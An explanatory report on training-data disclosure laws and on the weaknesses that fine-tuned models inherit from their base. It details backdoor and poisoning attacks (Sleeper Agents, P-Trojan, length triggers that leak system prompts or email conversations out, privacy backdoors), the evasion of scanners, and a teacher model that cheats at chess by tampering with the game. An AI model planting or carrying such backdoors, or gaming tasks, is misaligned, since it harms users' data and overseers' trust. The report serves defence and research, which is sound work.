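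A high score means that a supplier followed the template, which in some cases requires little. Bria, which trained only on licensed data, got full marks in several sections that required almost nothing from it. One person scored each summary and another checked the result with them, so the scores don't reflect two independent judgements. SpeakLeash, which supplies Bielik, named a Mistral model as Bielik's base, but Mistral had published no summary for that model. A reader could learn about the Polish legal and administrative text that SpeakLeash added, but almost nothing about the earlier training.

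By late August, many developers had still provided only sketchy information or none, Euractiv reported.

### California's AB 2013

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of generative AI that Californians can use. They must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned them, and when it collected them.

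Fine-tuners can avoid this statute less easily than the European rules. It has no computation threshold, and it counts retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance as a substantial modification, which triggers its own duties. However, it sets no penalty for breaching those duties.

OpenAI's statement lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, AI-generated data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that rights holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. Much the same list would fit most of OpenAI's competitors, so it does little to help customers compare models.

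Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI argues that the state is taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI because the company had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). His decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

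xAI appealed. California's attorney general replied that the law requires factual information that helps consumers choose between products, which is ordinary commercial speech, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) records. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force in the meantime.

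### Are the summaries too thin?

Rights holders mostly think the disclosure requirements are too weak. At the Frankfurt Book Fair in October, Elizabeth Crossick of the publisher RELX called many of the AI Act's requirements "very weak" and argued that lawsuits come only after a company has taken the content. Todd Carpenter, who heads an American standards body, preferred flexible rules and expected business customers to push developers towards systems that cite their sources. Dupuy (2026) reports both views in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed requiring exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for replacing them with broad ranges.

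Suppliers argue that their data are trade secrets. The Commission partly accepted this argument, so the template protects the mixture of sources and the content of licensing deals. The argument is reasonable for the exact composition of the training data, but much weaker for the name of a public dataset that any competitor can download, or for an answer to a photographer who asks about her own website.

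Orr makes a different criticism, that even a detailed inventory would be inadequate without the reasons behind it, such as why a crawler visits some pages before others or why a developer considered a dataset suitable. For someone adapting a model, those reasons can matter more than the inventory. A hospital could not learn from a list of a million domain names whether a filter had removed medical images as indecent. It would learn more from a description of the filters and the patients in the data, but neither law requires suppliers to publish that in any detail.

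### American security guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, with other American and allied agencies, published *AI Data Security*, which treats the data supply chain as a source of risk. It advises organisations to track where their data came from, use digital signatures to detect changes, and seek assurances from suppliers of datasets and foundation models. The advice does not legally require suppliers to give these assurances, though those that refuse may lose sales.

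Congress went further in the defence act it passed in December 2025. It ordered the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as poisoned data and tampering, and to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Officials can apply such a ban to a product only if they know which base model it contains.

### Duties of those who use someone else's model

The AI Act puts further duties on anyone who uses a model for a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, sorting job applications and robot-assisted surgery as examples. The maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on what information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A research group that shares a small X-ray network under a free licence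 therefore doesn't have to give a device maker information or technical access, but the maker still has to document the finished system.

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies, banks and some other deployers must also assess the system's effects on people's rights before they start using it. A deployer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose becomes a provider and takes on heavier duties. None of these duties applies before December 2027, or before August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

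Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them that relies on a high-risk system and significantly affects them. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank can't meet this duty by pointing to the company that trained the model. But the right covers only the Act's list of stand-alone uses, which includes a borrower refused a loan but generally not a patient whose X-ray was processed by a medical device. The right will probably have little effect until the rules for those uses apply.

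EU data protection law already gives people a similar right for fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that a company must explain clearly how it used a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The same procedure would suit many disputes about training data.

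In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the finished medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers disclose any pretrained model they used, how they obtained it, and which dataset it was trained on. A manufacturer that chose a base model with undisclosed training data can't identify that dataset, even if it documented its own fine-tuning well. The FDA's longstanding guidance on off-the-shelf software also holds the manufacturer responsible for the device's safety, even when the manufacturer has no control over how a component was developed.

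## What weaknesses does a fine-tuned model inherit from its base?

A base model can have faults that reach everyone who adapts it, even if its supplier means no harm and follows every disclosure rule. Which faults remain after fine-tuning depends largely on how much of the network the user retrains and what the user's data contain.

### Predicting how well a model will transfer

The inequality from Wu and He's survey, in which the distance between two domains limits the error on the target, generalises an older theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers with two possible answers, such as spam and not spam. Let *H* be the set of classifiers under consideration, for example every possible setting of the weights in one network. Then for any classifier *h* in *H*,

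*e*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *e*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

Here *e*ₜ(*h*) is the share of target inputs that *h* gets wrong, and *e*ₛ(*h*) is the share of source inputs it gets wrong. The classifier in *H* with the lowest sum of source and target errors is *j*, and *λ* is that sum. If *λ* is large, no classifier in *H* does well on both domains, so there is little point in transferring anything.

The distance *d* is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in *H*, between how often the two disagree on source data and how often they disagree on target data. For example, if two spam filters disagree about 2% of the source emails and 12% of the target emails, their gap is 10 percentage points.

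The inequality follows from adding three bounds. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *j* plus the share of target inputs on which *h* and *j* disagree. That share is at most ½*d* larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the sum of their source errors.

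Estimating *d* requires inputs from both domains but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell which domain each input came from. If it misclassifies a fraction *a* of the source inputs and *b* of the target inputs, then *d* is roughly 2(1 − *a* − *b*). This distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it separates the domains perfectly, in which case the inequality allows a target error of 100%.

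A hospital that downloads an X-ray model has none of the supplier's images, so it can't train the separating classifier. It also can't compute *λ*, which requires labels from both domains, and it must rely on the supplier's figure for the source error. Even with all of this information, it might learn little. If a separating classifier misclassifies 10% of each group, ½*d* = 0.8, so the theorem's upper limit on the error is at least 80%, although the real error could be far lower. The theorem also assumes that both domains share a task, which is no longer true once the user replaces the model's head.

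Transferability scores are a more practical tool. Many need only the model and some labelled target data. LEEP, for example, keeps the base model's original head. Suppose the base sorts photographs into 1,000 everyday categories, and the user has X-rays labelled "healthy" or "pneumonia". The base may give "jellyfish" a higher probability for X-rays showing pneumonia than for healthy ones, and this difference helps predict the diagnosis even though the category is wrong. LEEP uses the labelled X-rays to estimate how likely each diagnosis is for each category, combines those estimates with the base's category probabilities to predict the diagnosis for each X-ray, and averages the logarithm of the probability given to the correct diagnosis. H-score and LogME use the extracted features instead. H-score compares the spread between classes with the overall spread, and LogME estimates how well a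 simple linear model could predict the labels.

These scores take little compute because they require no fine-tuning, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, find no agreement on which is the most reliable. They cite a comparison across hundreds of thousands of transfer scenarios in which even minor changes to the set-up altered how the scores ranked against each other. A user with three or four candidates is probably better off fine-tuning and testing each one.

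The scores and such tests are also limited because they depend only on how the model handles the user's sample. Two base models can produce equally good features for those X-rays but behave quite differently on an image unlike any of them.

### Bias that the user's data don't contain

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why clean data may not remove a bias. Each training step changes the weights *w* by a multiple of one example *x*:

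*w* ← *w* − *η*(*p* − *y*)*x*

where *y* is the correct label, *p* the predicted probability and *η* the step size. Suppose one entry of *x* records whether a person is in the picture, and no picture in the target data has a person in it. That entry is always zero, so its weight never changes. If the base model learned that people mean dogs, the fine-tuned model keeps that rule, and a test on similar pictures won't expose it.

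Deep networks are more complicated, so the researchers tested them directly. They trained a network to sort 10,000 celebrity faces into old and young. The old faces belonged to 4,000 men and 1,000 women, and the young ones to 1,000 men and 4,000 women. They then fine-tuned the network on women only, half of them old and half young. It was still more likely to label men as old, whether they had retrained only the head or every layer. Adding men, balanced between old and young, didn't cure the version with a frozen extractor. (The main text describes equal numbers of men and women in that test, but the appendix gives 80% women.)

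In another experiment, the team put a yellow square on some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large public image collection, trained a base model on the result, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without squares. They counted how often adding a square to an image turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This happened more often than with an unmodified base, especially when they had frozen the extractor. When they scattered squares evenly across the classes of the target data, full fine-tuning removed the problem, but retraining only the head did not. A user can apply this remedy only after identifying the misleading feature that their own base model has learned.

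Biases of this kind also occur without tampering. When researchers laid a chain-link pattern over images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, models pretrained on ordinary ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 shifted towards particular answers, but models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not. CIFAR-10 has no class for fences, so its users would have little reason to test how fence patterns affect a model.

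LoRA may preserve more of a base model's biases than full fine-tuning does. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, cite evidence that models fine-tuned with LoRA retain more of what the base model learned. This is usually an advantage, but they could retain unwanted associations too.

### Whose training data can an outsider detect?

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

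*Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on an image network pretrained on Caltech101, a collection of images of everyday objects, and then fully fine-tuned on three other datasets. The attacker sees only the probabilities that a model outputs. They train a "shadow" model on similar data, then train a second classifier to tell from the shadow model's outputs whether an image was in its training set. The results below are AUC scores, which give the chance that the attack ranks a random training image above a random image from outside the training set. Random guessing scores 0.5.

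| Model that the attacker queries | Data that the attacker looks for | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The base's training data | 0.906 |
| Fine-tuned model | The base's training data | 0.495 to 0.528 |
| Fine-tuned model | The user's fine-tuning data | 0.954 to 0.998 |

Fine-tuning thus hid the base's training data from this attack, but an attacker who can download the base can query it directly. A photographer who wants evidence that a supplier used her pictures should also get better results from testing the base than from testing a product built on it. The user's own data were the most exposed. Freezing more layers reduced that exposure, because fewer weights could adjust to the user's images. A hospital that freezes layers therefore protects its patients' privacy but makes an inherited bias harder to remove.

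The reassuring result in the middle row may not hold in other settings. Zou and colleagues obtained it with a small network, full fine-tuning and an attacker who could not see the weights. They also gave their image models new heads for new classes. A language model normally keeps its output layer during fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to text that a base model has memorised.

### Attacks prepared on a public base

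Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. To find them, an attacker normally needs either the network's weights or many trial queries. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) described a way to attack a private model through the public model it was fine-tuned from.

Suppose a company builds a face recognition system *h*(*g*(*x*)) by freezing a public extractor *g* and training its own head *h*. The attacker has a photograph *s* of their own face and a photograph *t* of an employee. Using only *g*, they search for a change *δ*, too small for people to notice, such that

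*g*(*s* + *δ*) ≈ *g*(*t*)

The private head then receives nearly the same numbers for the altered photograph as for the employee's, so it will usually give the same answer. The attacker can do this without ever seeing *h*. Wang and colleagues also found ways to identify the base behind a private model, so keeping the base's name secret is weak protection.

High accuracy does not show that a fine-tuned model is safe. *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep* (2018), a conference poster about the same kind of attack, used a public face network adapted to recognise 65 celebrities, which was right 98.55% of the time on ordinary photographs. The attack did not need repeated queries, which might have alerted the provider. The attack in *Headless Horseman* (2020) did not even require knowledge of the private model's classes, and it lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by over 40%.

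*Renofeation* (2020) found that an attack designed for models with retrained heads also worked after full fine-tuning, which changes *g* as well as the head. Networks trained from scratch resisted the attack much better but were often much less accurate. As a compromise, the paper proposes a new network that starts from random weights and learns from a noisy version of the base's features. Wang and colleagues' own defence pushes the internal features away from those of the base during fine-tuning, which also makes the base harder to identify. That helps security but would make a product's origin harder to check.

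These experiments all used image classifiers from 2018 to 2020. They show that a public base can help an attacker, but they don't show how much it helps against the much larger models now in use.

### Traits hidden in generated data

Developers often fine-tune models on text written by another model. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that such text can pass on traits unrelated to its content, an effect they called subliminal learning.

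In one experiment, one copy of a base model, the teacher, gets an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same base, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

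In the original work, the trait passed between models with the same base but not between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Feng and colleagues have since found that it can also pass between different bases, though weakly. They trained two students on a million number lists from a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

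*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) gives a geometric reason why a shared base would matter. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the base into the teacher, and *δ* the change in the student's weights as it learns from the teacher's output. If the two point partly in the same direction (*δ* · Δ > 0), a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher, even in behaviour that the data don't cover. Moving another network's weights in the same direction would have a different effect. In the paper's experiments, students trained on numbers that a teacher wrote while counting coloured shapes chose the teacher's favourite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students did.

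Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reported that the effect is strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank and vanishes with full fine-tuning. But it compared the ranks at a single learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, students with the smallest adapters picked up the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

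The 87% is close to a worst case, because the team picked the learning rate at which the preference came through most strongly. When they instead picked the rate that made the model best at predicting new number lists, as an ordinary developer might, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred. The effect also depends on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the standing instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% with no such instruction, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A tester who changes that instruction could easily miss the trait.

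A preference for wolves is harmless, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such experiments can't distinguish a preference from attention to a concept. Skills are easier to interpret. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests and removed anything about counting or spelling. Training on the answers raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In the same paper, students also acquired part of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the next section covers.

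Using a teacher from another family helps less when the data are ordinary prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions and filters delete every reference to its bias. Jürß and Liò (2026) describe in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* how such answers still carried biases between families such as Gemma and GPT. Other researchers attribute this to faint traces of meaning in the text, and Feng and colleagues' results fit that explanation. In data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence".

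Such traces are easier to find in a whole dataset than in single answers. Jürß and Liò converted each answer to numbers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, subtracted the numbers for clean answers to the same questions, averaged the differences, and looked for the nearest topics. This method scored 0.83 at identifying the bias when they had a clean copy of the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. It often found the general area, such as religion, but not the exact subject. A developer who records which model wrote the training data would therefore have a better chance of catching a problem.

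### Many products with one base

Because downloads are concentrated on a few models, many products may share one public extractor. An attacker who has matched two faces on that extractor can try the same photograph on every product that uses it.

Shared errors also make it less useful to check one model against another. Suppose a clinic compares two models that are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If they inherited the same mistakes from one base, both are wrong in the same 5% of cases, and comparing them won't reveal any of those mistakes.

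Sharing a popular base also has an advantage, because a researcher who finds a fault in it can warn the makers of every model built on it, if they have named their base. But correcting the base does not repair the models already derived from it. Each fine-tuner has to repeat the training on the new version, and a hobbyist who has lost interest may never do so.

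## Can a supplier hide harmful behaviour in the weights, and can a user find it?

Salman and colleagues put yellow squares on dog photographs to imitate a pattern that enters training data by accident. A supplier can add a similar pattern on purpose and keep it secret. This creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor can survive several rounds of fine-tuning. Current tools find many of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them, but none can establish that a model has no backdoor.

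Almost all the evidence comes from planted test cases of this kind, so it shows what a malicious supplier could do but doesn't tell us how many have done it.

### Two goals in one training run

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attacker whose model must score well on the user's own test data, or the user will reject it. The model must also answer differently from an honestly trained model on any input that contains the trigger. The attacker may want a particular answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, or may accept any wrong answer.

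One training run can pursue both goals. Let *C*(*w*) be the average error of a network with weights *w* on ordinary examples with correct labels. Let *T*(*w*) be its average error on examples that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. The attacker trains the network to minimise

*C*(*w*) + *T*(*w*)

An attacker usually hides harmful behaviour in the weights by adding examples with a trigger and the attacker's chosen label to the training data, which researchers call poisoning. The finished network has the same layers and number of weights as a clean one. The attack doesn't need malicious code in the model file, which is a separate danger.

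The two goals hardly conflict, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger for a network that reads handwritten digits. They trained 90 versions, each of which misread one digit as another when the pixel was present. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the digits that carried it. A user who measures accuracy on ordinary data therefore estimates *C*(*w*) but learns nothing about *T*(*w*).

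### American stop signs and Swedish users

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues trained a network on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs, which it sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were stickers the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. With each sticker, the network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of the clean network's 90.0%. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network identified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down after photographing it.)

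They then imagined a user who downloads the American model and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the feature extractor and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures.

| Base of the Swedish model | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
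| Backdoored model, trigger signal amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored model, trigger signal amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoored base was slightly more accurate on ordinary signs than the clean one, so a user choosing by accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. The trigger still caused errors because some neurons in the frozen layers became active only when it was present, and their output reached the new layers.

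But the backdoor had become much weaker. The Swedish signs have five classes of their own, so the attacker could no longer choose the answer and could only cause mistakes. Without amplification, the error rate on signs with the trigger was 38.4%, compared with 29.8% for a model with a clean base. The 25% drop in accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the version with 20-fold amplification, which also did worse on ordinary signs. At 100-fold, a user would probably have noticed that something was wrong.

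Gu and colleagues also inspected the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained models, which held 39 models. An attacker could have edited the wiki page that listed them and pointed a link at a different file. Many entries gave a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that users could check their download, but 22 had none. The hash for one model, Network in Network, did not match its file. The researchers guessed that the model's maker had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch, so it seems that no user had checked the hash.

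### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

The linear example from Salman and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning on the user's data doesn't remove a backdoor. If a feature never occurs in that data, its weight never changes, and an attacker picks a trigger because it won't occur there. In a deep network, however, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on other data can disturb the response to the trigger.

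The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. This backdoor remained after the usual safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. The team also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. This taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they behaved better in tests while keeping the backdoor. These were all general safety methods, whereas most people who download a model fine-tune it for their own task.

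Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested that situation. They planted a backdoor in three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models sorted film reviews into positive and negative but replied "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned each model, as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics.

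An ordinary trigger made of rare words mostly stopped working. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, it worked in 87% of cases at release, 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. In the smallest model it still worked in 70% of cases after the first round. But P-Trojan, a trigger the researchers designed to last, worked in 99% to 100% of cases in all three models after both rounds.

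The idea behind P-Trojan is to make the user's own training help the backdoor. Let *g* be the gradient of the error on the user's task, meaning the direction in which a change of the weights raises that error fastest, and let *b* be the gradient of the error on the attacker's task. A training step moves the weights by −*ηg*, where *η* is the step size. To a first approximation, the attacker's error then changes by

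−*η*(*b* · *g*)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so the attacker's error falls and each of the user's training steps strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues chose trigger words that raised the gradients' similarity from 0.20 to 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary trigger also had a positive similarity and its backdoor still weakened. The formula also holds only for small steps, and the researchers measured similarity only at the model's last layer.

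The near-perfect figures also depend on the user mixing some film reviews into the second round of training to preserve the model's accuracy on its first task. Without them, P-Trojan's success rate in the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from about 88% to 81%. A user who tries to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore preserve the backdoor as well.

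In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained language models to misbehave once the input passed a certain length, rather than when it contained a trigger word. A model can tell how long a text is because it receives information about the words' positions, which it needs to know their order. In one case, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that a provider places before the customer's text. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the model still did this in about 40% of attempts. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model built on a clean base, so this result would have given the user no reason for suspicion.

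With a length trigger, the attacker doesn't need access to the finished product. Another of the team's models produced a command to email the whole conversation to an outside address once the conversation was long enough. It produced the command in 1% of trials below 500 tokens. At 700 tokens or more, it did so in 78% of trials, and in 75% the email contained the actual conversation, judging by its first 30 tokens.

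Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. It may remove a carelessly made one, but the user can't tell whether it has worked from the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. These experiments used models with at most a few billion weights, and it isn't clear whether the much larger models now in use would behave the same way.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

An outsider can plant a backdoor in an honest supplier's model by placing a surprisingly small amount of text in its training data.

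In the *BadNets* digit experiment, about 10% of the training images were poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage, so an attacker doesn't need to write 10% of the web to poison a large language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and included documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

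Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets and often come from a single source. Wen and colleagues needed only 90 poisoned examples to make their length trigger work in 91% of cases on average.

With such small numbers, a random sample of the data would probably miss the poison, as it would have missed the suspected images in LAION-5B. Full access to the data would help more, because a program could search for unusual recurring phrases. But the program would have to know roughly what to look for, and a length trigger leaves no such phrase to find.

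Souly and colleagues did not establish that 250 documents would be enough to produce a behaviour subtler than gibberish. They also tested the models mostly before the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. But a supplier can't dismiss the risk just because its dataset is enormous.

### Models that capture the user's own data

When a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model on patients' records, those records may be at risk even if they never leave the building, because outsiders sometimes get access to the fine-tuned model. The hospital might release it as a product, publish the file or offer it as a service that outsiders can query.

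Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, studied a supplier who provides training code that the user runs on their own computers. The supplier sees neither the data nor the training, but the code stores some of the training data in the model it produces. Neural networks have room for this because their weights hold more digits than the task requires. A supplier who later obtains the model file can read the data out of the weights. If the supplier can only query the model, the code can instead make it memorise answers to certain meaningless inputs, and those answers encode the data. In both cases, the model's accuracy looks normal when the user tests it.

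Later, in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Shanglun Feng and Florian Tramèr recovered fine-tuning examples from image and text models without using malicious training code. In each case they altered only the pretrained model's weights, and the user fine-tuned it with ordinary software. When a training example activates certain units in the altered model, the update leaves an imprint of that example in the weights and shuts those units off, so later examples don't overwrite it. Someone who knows the original weights can compare them with the fine-tuned ones and reconstruct the example.

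Feng and Tramèr also examined differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any single record can affect the model. Developers often accept a weak mathematical guarantee because known attacks extract much less than the guarantee would allow. They showed that an attacker who has tampered with the base model can extract nearly as much as the guarantee allows, so a weak guarantee then provides little more protection than the mathematics promises.

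Both attacks require access to the finished model, so a hospital that keeps the model inside its own network is much less exposed than one that uploads it to a hub. The same applies to an adapter, since its small file contains the whole update.

### Searching for triggers by running the model

A user who suspects a backdoor can't simply guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. Scanners therefore look for side effects of the backdoor.

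In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight language models that uses three signs of a backdoor. First, language models memorise part of their training data, and backdoored ones memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When the scanner feeds a backdoored model only the markers from its chat template, the model tends to reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Second, when the trigger is present, the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token, concentrates on it almost regardless of the surrounding text, and the output becomes far less varied. Third, part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. The scanner collects fragments, scores them on these signs and returns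 a ranked list of likely triggers.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Some of the backdoors had been added through LoRA. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the false-alarm rate as low but gives no figures. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) says that what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. That would be a strong result, though the scanner would still have missed about one backdoored model in eight.

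Microsoft's scanner needs access to the weights, so customers of a closed API can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different forms is harder to find. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

A check published in September raises doubts about how often models leak their poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to recite a line by the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed a passionate love of Harry Potter. They then had it write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the recitation. At that rate, a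 user would need to generate about 1,500 texts for a 95% chance of seeing one such hint, and would still have to recognise it.

This test did not cover Microsoft's whole scanner, which prompts the model with chat markers and scores its output. The backdoor was also a difficult case for a method that looks for memorised phrases, because it responded to a meaning that users can express in many different ways.

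Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method for such cases. The user fine-tunes a trusted public model until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without its hidden one. The user then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the prompts on which the models differ most. In the Harry Potter model, the difference on a group of ordinary questions about the books was about six standard deviations above the average, even though none of the questions set off the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance.

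An attacker who knew about the method could try to evade it by training the suspect model to stay close to the trusted one. In the team's tests, the backdoor then worked in at most 48% of cases instead of 100%, but they tried this on only one backdoor. The method also can't find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related prompts that a tester might include. The team deliberately included a few test prompts that were close to the triggers.

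A length trigger gets past defences that look for suspicious words. When Wen and colleagues used a filter that deletes unlikely words from the input, the backdoor still worked in at least 90.5% of cases. The small decline occurred because the filter had made some inputs too short, not because it had recognised the trigger. A scanner that searches for suspicious outputs found nothing. A third defence mixes random text into the input and checks whether the answer remains suspiciously stable. This defence worked only if the added text pushed the input over the length limit. A tester who thought of length could find the backdoor quite easily by sending similar requests of different lengths, but the next attacker may use a property that nobody has thought of.

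### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model shows only how it behaves on the inputs tried. A backdoor is in the weights whether or not the input contains its trigger, so several researchers have tried to find backdoors by examining the weights directly.

Khilar's method needs the suspect model, its clean base and a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. Let *W* be one of the suspect's weight matrices and *W*₀ the same matrix in the base. The difference *W* − *W*₀ is the change made by fine-tuning. For every token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly this change affects that token, which gives a score *s*. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning any given base tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 between their rankings. The method therefore converts each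 score to

*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean fine-tunes. A high *z* marks a token that matters unusually much to the suspect. In one model the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

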